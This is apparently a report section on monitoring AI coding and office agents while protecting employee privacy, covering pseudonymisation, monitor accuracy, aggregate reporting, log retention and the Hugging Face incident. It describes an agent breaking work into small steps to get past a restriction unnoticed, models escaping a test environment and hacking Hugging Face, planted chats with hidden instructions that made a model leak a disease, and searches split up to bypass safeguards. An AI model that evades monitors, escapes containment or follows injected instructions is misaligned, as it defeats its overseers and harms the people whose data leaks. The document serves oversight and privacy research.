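If a permanent code replaces each employee's name in the logs, a reviewer can see that five alerts came from the same person, but anyone who recognises her in one session has identified her in all of them. Using a new code for every session prevents this, but the reviewer can no longer see that the alerts are connected. Changing the codes monthly is a reasonable compromise. The employer should generate the codes at random rather than by hashing email addresses, because anyone with a staff list can hash each address and match the results to the codes.

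The main weakness of codes is that the payroll analyst's team leader would still recognise her from the text, as surely as from a dated summary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns more generally that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. Codes therefore protect employees best when the reviewer works in another office and doesn't know them.

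### Letting a monitor read first

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is the largest documented use of an automated monitor. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the system covered more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, with gaps mainly in custom or local setups. The model GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session within 30 minutes of it ending, assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people.

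OpenAI's monitor had the full context: the employee's messages, the agent's answers and written reasoning, and its tool calls and their results. In five months it read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many because OpenAI's testers had deliberately provoked the agent. None of the real sessions reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming.

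One case shows why OpenAI gave the monitor so much material. An agent that received an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around the restriction, and split its work into small steps so that none looked suspicious on its own. A monitor that had only a list of separate tool calls could easily have missed the pattern. OpenAI found that the wording of its standing instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and changing the instructions made such incidents less frequent.

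The monitor flagged every incident employees had reported separately, and found others. This is encouraging but weak evidence of how much it catches, because employees report only what they notice. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many harmful sessions the monitor misses. Its coding agents could reach code behind the company's own safeguards, which justifies closer monitoring than most office agents need.

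### Is it surveillance if only a machine reads?

OpenAI argues that showing people only the suspicious sessions limits how much of their colleagues' work they read. The argument has some merit, because an automated monitor can clear the payroll analyst's session without any colleague reading it. If the employer then deletes the text, nobody learns about the hospital.

But a flag from the monitor can still lead a person to read an employee's session, and the employee can't know which sentence might trigger it. No employer could pay people to read 80,000 sessions a day, so the software allows more scrutiny than was possible before. The employer can also repurpose the monitor in an afternoon, since changing a few words in its instructions would make it look for employees who work slowly instead of agents that exceed their permissions.

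European law treats automated reading as an interference with privacy, though a milder one than reading by a person. The GDPR covers the processing of personal data whether or not a person looks at it. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception by intelligence agencies affects privacy from the start, and that the interference grows as analysts get closer to examining a particular person's messages. The same gradation makes sense at work, even though employers are not intelligence agencies.

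Having a machine read all the logs is still surveillance, and how intrusive it is depends mostly on what the monitor may report. A monitor that can only report agent faults from a fixed list reveals little about the employee. If it can also write free-form summaries or answer a manager's questions, the employer can learn almost as much from it as from a person who had read and remembered every message. Employees or their representatives should be able to see the monitor's instructions and be told when they change.

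### Eighty false alarms a day

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees runs 80,000 agent sessions a day, and one session in 100,000 is harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. With these invented figures, human reviewers would receive about 80 harmless sessions a day and, on average, less than one harmful session.

| | Per day | Per year of 250 working days |
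|---|---|---|
| Sessions the monitor reads | 80,000 | 20 million |
| Harmful sessions | 0.8 | 200 |
| Harmful sessions it flags | 0.72 | 180 |
| Harmless sessions it flags | about 80 | about 20,000 |

People open about 81 sessions a day, roughly one in every thousand, and more than 99% of the sessions they open are harmless. The monitor is quite accurate, but harmless sessions so outnumber harmful ones that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Catching every harmful session would barely change the proportion of opened sessions that are harmless. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would leave eight false alarms a day, and about 92% of opened sessions would still be harmless.

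People read almost none of the sessions, but the false alarms still average ten a year per employee. If they fell at random, almost everyone would have a session opened within a year. In practice, they would fall more heavily on some employees than others. Payroll staff open salary files and security testers attack systems as part of their jobs, so a monitor will flag them more often than people who write newsletters.

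OpenAI's figures suggest that a company can do better. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, its monitor raised a moderate alert in at most one session in 20,000. At that rate, the company in the example would get about four alerts a day. The comparison is loose because it leaves out lower-level alerts and because OpenAI used one of its strongest models for monitoring.

Pseudonymous review changes who can connect those sessions with a name. Suppose reviewers see only codes, and request the name in every harmful case and in the one false alarm out of 20 where they need to ask the employee what she meant. They would learn roughly five names a day instead of 81, or about 1,200 a year instead of 20,000. Reviewers who don't know whose session they are reading also can't be harder on a colleague they dislike.

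Replacing names with codes doesn't reduce the amount of text that people read. A reviewer would still read about the analyst's hospital appointment, although he wouldn't know whose it was. He can read less by starting with the agent's actions and the passage that caused the alert, and opening the rest only if those leave the matter unclear. About 85% of the names he learned in this example would still belong to innocent employees, so an employer should talk to a named employee before assuming they did anything wrong.

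### A second person to reveal a name

The reviewer should not be able to look up an employee's name without a second person's approval. The reviewer writes down why they need the name, the second person approves or refuses, and the system records the request, the decision and both identities. Anthropic's Smart Reports also log when a viewer reveals names, but they don't require a second person's approval each time.

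The AEPD recommends a similar "four eyes" check, in which two people verify the results of automated processes that strongly affect people's rights. Requiring this check before names in the logs are revealed protects employees from curious colleagues and from managers who want to find out who is asking the agent about redundancy pay.

Requiring a second person's approval fails if that person approves everything. The AEPD's conditions for effective human supervision are a good test. The person needs the authority to overrule the outcome, independence from pressure, enough information and enough time. A junior colleague who reports to the reviewer is not independent. Somebody from the data protection office would be a better choice, and a manager in the employee's own department should not take part.

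Stopping an agent in an emergency doesn't require skipping the procedure. If an agent is deleting a database, the security team can stop it by its session number without knowing who started it. The team may need the name a few minutes later to ask the employee what else the agent was doing, so the company needs a second approver on call at night. If it can't arrange that, it could allow one person to reveal the name and require a review the next morning.

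### Deleting the text first

Prompts can still embarrass the employees who wrote them after they have stopped being useful for safety. An employer can therefore delete the text after about 30 days, for example, and keep a coded record of times, tools and outcomes for longer. The AEPD calls for strict retention deadlines for each category of data. An employer that trusts its monitor could go further and, within days, delete the text of any session the monitor has cleared.

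Once the text is removed from the logs, the employer can still tell that an agent opened the salary file in November and which code it worked under, but not whether the employee asked it to open the file.

Early deletion fails if copies of the text survive in backups or a security system. A log protected by a chain of hashes has to be designed for deletion from the start. The company can store the text separately and put only a keyed hash of it in the log, so that it can later delete the text without breaking the chain.

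The metadata also needs to be deleted after a set period. A year of session times recorded under one code would show when an employee starts work, takes her holidays and stays up late, and somebody who knew her could probably recognise her from the pattern.

### Reporting only on groups

For many purposes, nobody needs to see individual sessions. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, reports what large numbers of people do without showing their conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. Claude describes each remaining group, and a final automated check removes descriptions that contain private information.

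In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. Summarizing them reduced this to about 1.5%, and none of the final descriptions contained any. The automated checker that produced these figures was right 98% of the time on 1,237 test examples.

Reports on groups of conversations can reveal some dangers that are not visible in single conversations. Anthropic used its tool Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam, although each conversation looked harmless. But Clio is less reliable on harmful subjects. When Tamkin and colleagues tested it on artificial conversations, it identified the topic correctly for 84% of those on harmful subjects, compared with 94% of those on ordinary ones.

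A group report also can't establish what one agent did. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company uses a different version of Clio for safety work, and a few authorized staff can trace its results to individual accounts. An employer that adopts group reports will need a similar way to trace them back to single sessions, with the same controls on names.

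Aggregation also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside institutions studied about 250,000 conversations each. A badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and the researchers couldn't read the originals to check. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong, so an employer that asked "what did the agent do wrong?" would get an alarming report about good sessions.

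Before publishing the results, Anthropic asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that in two weeks the team identified nobody, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The appendix also explains how readers can sometimes work out a hidden number. If a report on 100 conversations lists 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. In a small department, the manager might well remember which employee was that frustrated.

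*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows that an attacker can defeat Clio's minimum group size by planting chats. The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio, using public chats mixed with invented medical conversations. If the minimum was 50, an attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom planted 49 chats that matched those details. The system grouped the target's chat with the planted ones, which brought the group up to the minimum. Instructions hidden in the planted chats then made the model name the target's disease in its description of the group.

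With 1,000 chats in the system, the attacker could extract the disease almost without error from up to 65% of the target chats, depending on the model. For the Claude models, the figure was 17%. It fell to 2% with 100,000 chats, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The automated privacy check caught none of the 163 successful leaks the researchers gave it and gave more than half of them its best score.

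Differential privacy adds random noise so that no single conversation can change the result much. At the stronger of two settings, it made the attacker's answers far less reliable. It also makes the reports less useful.

Anthropic considers the attack impractical because an outsider doesn't know when the company will sample conversations or what it will ask, and the planted chats would have to be picked at random from a huge number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know the timing and the questions, and that the Imperial College audit did not test for this. Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for Claude's public users. It would be much weaker for an employer that ran a similar tool on one department, where a colleague could know the date of the report and start 49 sessions that morning.

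### When redacted conversations leave the company

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. An AI tool called Anthropic Interviewer had conducted them, and Anthropic had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 scientists who had mentioned published work and used a language model with web search to look for it. She matched six of the scientists to specific publications. Some of these were theses with a single author, which identified the scientist outright.

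Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The models' safeguards didn't prevent the attack, because Li had divided the job into harmless-looking searches. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the answers correct but couldn't confirm them with certainty.

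In the same study, the agent tried to identify 338 users of the online forum Hacker News after the researchers had removed their names and links. It identified 67% of them, and 90% of the answers it gave were right. These users had originally linked their profiles to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than users who try to stay hidden.

This is the incident Wilkins had in mind when he doubted the anonymity of Smart Reports. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the tool had told participants in the general workforce interviews that nobody would attribute their comments to them personally, so some of them may well have expected more privacy protection.

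Scientists are easy to identify because, unlike most payroll analysts, they publish detailed accounts of their work. But a company's tickets, calendars and file histories can also reveal who ran a session, and the search covers 2,000 people instead of everyone on the internet. Before sending coded sessions to an outside testing firm, an employer should try to identify the employees itself, using whatever the firm could find. At the price Li paid, testing 1,000 sessions would cost less than $500.

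## Do privacy limits make oversight of agents weaker?

Privacy limits can weaken oversight, but how much depends on what they restrict. An employer can limit the text it stores, the names attached to that text, how long it keeps both, which sessions it records, or how it uses the results. Researchers have mostly measured the effect of removing text. For the other limits, the evidence comes from a few real incidents and from workplaces without AI agents.

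### Monitors that see only actions

AI developers have studied this question because they want to catch misbehaving agents by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI ran 13 evaluations in 24 environments, comparing monitors that saw only the agent's actions and answers, only its chain of thought, or everything. Monitors that could read the chain of thought generally caught more than those limited to actions, and they gained more from extra computing time.

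*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise reports much lower scores for monitors that see only actions. In several of its examples, a small model mentioned a hint from the prompt in its reasoning, but its final answer omitted the explanation linking the answer to the hint, so a monitor without the reasoning had no evidence of that link.

The leading developers now publish such comparisons for their own models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind report results for all three views, and Anthropic compares monitors with and without reasoning on one set of tests. The companies use different tasks and measures, so nobody can yet say how much detection an employer would typically lose.

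These results are weaker evidence against privacy limits than they appear, because the chain of thought is the agent's text, not the employee's. "Action-only" monitors usually still read what the user typed. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave their monitors the user's messages, the tool calls and the results in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. *How does information access affect LLM monitors?* divides only the agent's output, counting tool calls as actions and everything else as reasoning. An employer that dropped the reasoning from its logs could detect much less misbehavior and still keep the payroll analyst's sentence about the hospital. She would gain some privacy only where the agent's reasoning had repeated her words.

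Many employers never receive the agent's reasoning anyway, so their monitors are already weaker for reasons unrelated to employee privacy. Anthropic leaves the reasoning out of session transcripts and removes it from Claude Code's telemetry. Davies and Bearman explain that developers guard raw reasoning partly because competitors could train models on it and partly because it can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

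A monitor that can't see an agent's reasoning can still be useful. Storf and colleagues tested such monitors on 7,500 sessions, in half of which an agent had secretly completed a harmful extra task, such as adding a hidden administrator account. The researchers had tuned the monitors only on invented sessions, but the monitors could still distinguish the harmful sessions from the others to a meaningful degree. The test excluded sessions in which the agent tried the harmful task and failed, so it provides little evidence about how well the monitors detect failed attempts.

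Reading an agent's reasoning may also become less of an advantage. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that its model GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", and Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models. If this continues, monitors will depend more on prompts, tool arguments and results, which contain most of the personal data. Limits on text could then weaken oversight more than they do now.

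### Removing the employee's words

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical case for keeping prompts. It describes Uber's monitoring system, which covers more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Ordinary security software can record that an agent wrote a file, but not why. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, and it reads her login keys and contacts an outside website. A monitor with access to her prompt can detect that the agent did something she didn't ask for.

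The argument is convincing, but Li and colleagues' published tests don't isolate the value of the prompt. They did measure the effect of other changes. On a test with 42 attacks, the system caught 67%, compared with 57% when it had no access to the source code of the agent's tools. When every session went straight to the slower and more thorough check, it caught about 80%, but each task cost 29% more and two of the 260 harmless tasks set off false alarms. In this test, Uber's preference for cheap monitoring with few false alarms therefore reduced detection more than losing the source code did. Neither the source code nor the thorough check required more information about employees.

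*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of missing prompts. It tests a method for judging whether attacks on different agents belong to the same campaign. The method is scored by AUC, where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without prompts, the score fell slightly in the main collection of sessions but was close to 0.5 in two others. Removing tool arguments and results made almost no difference in two of the three collections. Removing the times made no difference, because the method gave timing no weight. These were stress tests on existing research data rather than company logs.

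Some attacks leave traces that contain no conversation. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two records of the same 4,047 sessions. One held the prompt, the conversation and the descriptions of the tools, and the other held the requests the agent's programs made to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a website. The operating-system record alone was enough to detect many attacks, though combining the two generally worked better because each revealed attacks that the other did not.

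An employer could therefore do part of its monitoring without using anyone's prompts. But King and colleagues' operating-system record included full file paths, which can also reveal personal information, such as a folder called "grievance".

The effect on oversight also depends on how an employer removes information. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, ran simulated data workflows with deliberate faults, including agents that fetched the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program then tried to repair each fault using a reduced version of the workflow's record. When identifiers were blanked out, the program could not tell whether the records belonged to the customer in the request. Replacing the identifiers with consistent codes let it make that comparison and lost none of the successful repairs.

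| What the researchers removed | Task | Full record | Reduced record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, main collection (*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*) | Link related attacks | 0.818 | 0.784 |
| Prompts, LangGraph sessions (*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*) | Link related attacks | 0.664 | 0.564 |
| Prompts, OpenClaw sessions (*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*) | Link related attacks | 0.704 | 0.581 |
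| Identifiers, blanked out (Xu and colleagues) | End with correct output | 210 of 210 | 140 of 210 |
| Everything except metadata (Xu and colleagues) | End with correct output | 210 of 210 | 115 of 210 |
| Identifiers, replaced with consistent codes (Xu and colleagues) | End with correct output | 210 of 210 | 210 of 210 |

Blanking out identifiers also did little to protect customers. After the software had removed everything that looked like an email address or account number, a simple matching program could still identify the customer in 225 of 240 runs, often because an encoded copy of the address remained elsewhere. The same program identified nobody from the coded records. However, from each of the 15 versions in the main comparison, someone who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs. Removing certain record counts from one of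 these versions prevented this identification, and the diagnostic program could still make every repair. Xu and colleagues designed the codes for the same types of identifier that their matching program searched for, so real logs would probably leak more.

In the payroll case, a reviewer could use consistent codes in place of names to check whether the agent opened the records the analyst had asked for, without learning whose they were. But the codes can't show whether the analyst's instructions covered the salary file.

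Metadata alone, such as a session's length, can help a reviewer decide which sessions to review first. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that failed sessions tend to be longer than successful ones. But when failures are rare, most of the sessions a monitor flags are fine, and the paper recommends using such monitors only to rank sessions for review. An employer could rank sessions by metadata and open the text of only the first few, but it would need to have kept the text.

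### Finding the incident and finding the employee

Detecting an incident seldom requires the employee's name. Many of King and colleagues' detectors used counts, such as the number of files opened, and the monitors in Storf and colleagues' tests assessed an agent's actions without information about who employed whom.

Knowing something about the employee can reduce false alarms. At Uber, 49% of the alerts that analysts reviewed were false. Another 17% correctly flagged activity that was harmless, mostly attacks by the company's own security testers as part of their job. Li and colleagues conclude that the detector should consider the type of user. A label such as "security tester" would probably be enough, although in a small team a job title can identify a person as easily as a name can.

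Names matter more once an investigation begins. When Uber found passwords and access keys that had left the company, it had to contact the teams that owned them to get them replaced. Similarly, the reviewer of the payroll analyst's session may have to ask her what she meant. Getting a second person's approval before revealing her name takes some time, but the monitor has already found the session by then.

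Sessions are harder to link without names, and codes that last long enough to link them weaken privacy. When Xu and colleagues kept the same codes across sessions, software could identify with perfect accuracy which sessions shared a customer and a data set.

In the best-known agent incident so far, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Labels that traced the activity to particular agents might have shortened those three days, but an employee's name would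 hardly have helped.

### How long incidents stay hidden

The Hugging Face case also shows that an employer that deletes records early might lose the earliest evidence of an incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first known sign to 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents on a shared server. The alert that led to the discovery came 68 days later, on 19 July.

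| Event | Date | Days before the alert | Still available with 30-day deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note to other agents | 12 May | 68 | No |
| First unintended internet access | 26 May | 54 | No |
| Administrator access to the shared server | 26 June | 23 | Yes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 8 | Yes |

A company that deleted its records after 30 days could still have investigated the break-in, but not how the behaviour began. OpenAI found in the models' training records that cheating and unauthorized communication had been increasing. With a 90-day limit, it would still have had the message from 12 May.

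These records came from training runs and tests in which agents worked without instructions from employees. They probably contained little about staff, so privacy law is unlikely to have required OpenAI to delete them early. Employers can likewise keep logs from agents that nobody directs much longer than logs full of employees' prompts.

One incident is a poor basis for a retention period, and figures for ordinary cyberattacks vary. *M-Trends 2025*, from the security company Mandiant, reported a median of 11 days before discovery. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gave an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. The two figures are not directly comparable, because IBM's includes containment and a few very slow cases can raise an average a great deal. Keeping text for 30 days would cover many intrusions, and 90 days would cover more. Some would take longer to discover,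 but it is hard to see how they could justify keeping everyone's prompts for six years.

Keeping records longer doesn't help if nobody acts on them. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. At Uber, which keeps its records for 13 months, exposed passwords had often left the company before anyone saw the alert. Uber therefore added a check that scans prompts for passwords and can block them before they reach the model. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. Such a check can work without storing the prompt.

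An employer that never stored the text of requests and answers can't recover it after an incident, because switching on content logging captures only future requests, as *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) notes. The paper also describes tools that keep metadata longer than text. Helicone, a monitoring product, sets a three-month limit on keeping requests and answers but no limit on metadata. LiteLLM, which passes requests to different models, never deletes its spending records by default. An employer could try to infer from this metadata which employees often ask about health. Deleting only the text therefore makes incidents harder to investigate and protects employees less than they may expect.

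### Sessions that leave no record

Some privacy settings hide whole sessions from monitoring. Under zero data retention, Claude Code sessions don't appear in Anthropic's Smart Reports or its Compliance API. Companies can't use Smart Reports if they manage their own encryption keys, use Anthropic's set-up for American health privacy law, or run the model through their own cloud provider, and these companies often have the most sensitive data.

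Losing Smart Reports reduces safety only slightly, because Anthropic designed them to track use and costs, not to catch misbehaving agents. Losing the transcripts matters much more. But zero data retention applies to what the provider keeps, so the employer can still send Claude Code's telemetry to its own servers. The employer then has to store and protect the text itself, which a company that chose zero data retention may have wanted to avoid.

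The Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of how much warning an employer can lose when some agents go unmonitored. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents, but those monitors did not run on the tests in which the models escaped. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitor with knowledge of the incident. The gap had nothing to do with privacy, but an employer that leaves its agents unmonitored for privacy reasons has the same gap.

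It is unclear how many employers do so. CPO Magazine's article about a company that wouldn't monitor its coding agents rests on a conversation the author overheard, and it describes other firms as hesitant without giving figures. The fear is plausible, because fines for monitoring employees make the news more often than fines for not monitoring an agent. Some caution is also justified, since a German company may have to wait for its works council's agreement. But a company that lets agents change its databases while it waits has chosen to take that risk. It could also delay deploying the agents, or start with those that nobody directs.

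Monitoring can also cover more agents while collecting less about each employee. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a program that looks for unapproved AI agents on work laptops. It never reads prompts, conversations or the contents of files. If it finds an access key for an AI service, it records that the key exists but not the key itself. It reports what it finds and can ask the user to acknowledge a notice, but it doesn't block or remove the agent. The employer can then talk to the employee about the agent. Learning that an unapproved agent exists may be more useful to the employer than collecting another month of prompts from agents it already knows about.

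### Can surveillance make agents harder to see?

Employees who feel watched may hide what they do by using an unapproved tool, leaving things out of their prompts, or keeping quiet when an agent makes a mistake. If many of them did this, an employer could collect more data and still know less about its agents.

In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School studied concealment at a mobile phone plant in China where managers could see every production line. Researchers working undercover found that employees knew faster ways to do the job but hid them whenever a manager came near, because it was easier to look obedient than to explain an improvement. When Bernstein put curtains around some of the lines, their output rose by 10 to 15%.

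Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with AI agents. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 57% of employees hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own. They may have feared monitoring, but they may also have feared looking lazy or breaking a rule, so the survey doesn't show that less monitoring would bring them back to approved tools.

Evidence about prompts is more limited. *I, Robot?* (2025) includes a diary by a person who logged their own conversations to personalise an AI speech aid. Within two weeks, they were avoiding words and tones they would normally have used. The diary covers one person, outside an office, who recorded conversations with friends as well as colleagues. Employees could plausibly hold back in the same way with a workplace agent, but nobody has measured how often they do.

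Employees can sometimes be less candid in their prompts without harming oversight. If the payroll analyst leaves out her hospital appointment, she protects her privacy and the reviewer loses almost no useful information. But an employee who worries about looking clumsy may also write shorter instructions or avoid correcting the agent in writing. Coding agents overstepped more often when the prompt did not spell out what the user had agreed to, so guarded prompts could make agents behave worse and make their behavior harder to judge.

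Silence about mistakes would probably do the most damage. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found that units with more approachable leaders reported more errors. She concluded that their staff were more willing to discuss mistakes, not that they made more. The study covered too few units to prove the cause. A nurse whose mistake could harm a patient also has stronger reasons to speak up than an analyst with a wrong spreadsheet.

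Employee reports can also help test automated monitoring. OpenAI used them to check whether its monitor was missing incidents. If employees stop reporting because a report will count against them, the company loses both their warnings and one of its few independent checks on the monitor.

### The most and least costly limits

Of the privacy limits, restricting how an employer may use its logs weakens detection least. Uber allows only security staff to see its agent records, and under that rule it still found hundreds of exposed credentials. A ban on using logs to appraise employees leaves every prompt available for monitoring. It may even improve oversight if employees hide less when their managers can't read their sessions, though for AI agents this remains an inference. The restriction must not stop safety information from reaching people who can act on it. OpenAI's warning from late May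 didn't reach the people leading the response in July, even though no privacy rule blocked it.

Hiding employees' names barely weakens oversight as long as a reviewer can recover them quickly. Deleting text after a monitor has read it doesn't affect detection, but it makes incidents discovered late harder to explain, so how long a company should keep the text depends on how long its incidents usually take to surface. Withholding prompts from the monitor is riskier. The measured losses in detection range from slight to nearly complete, and no study has yet tested an ordinary office agent.

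Not monitoring agents at all would weaken oversight more than any other privacy limit, and the GDPR does not require it. An employer that has to make concessions to its works council or data protection officer should therefore first restrict managers' access to the monitoring records, then remove employees' names, then shorten how long the records are kept. It should keep at least some monitoring of every agent that can do serious damage.
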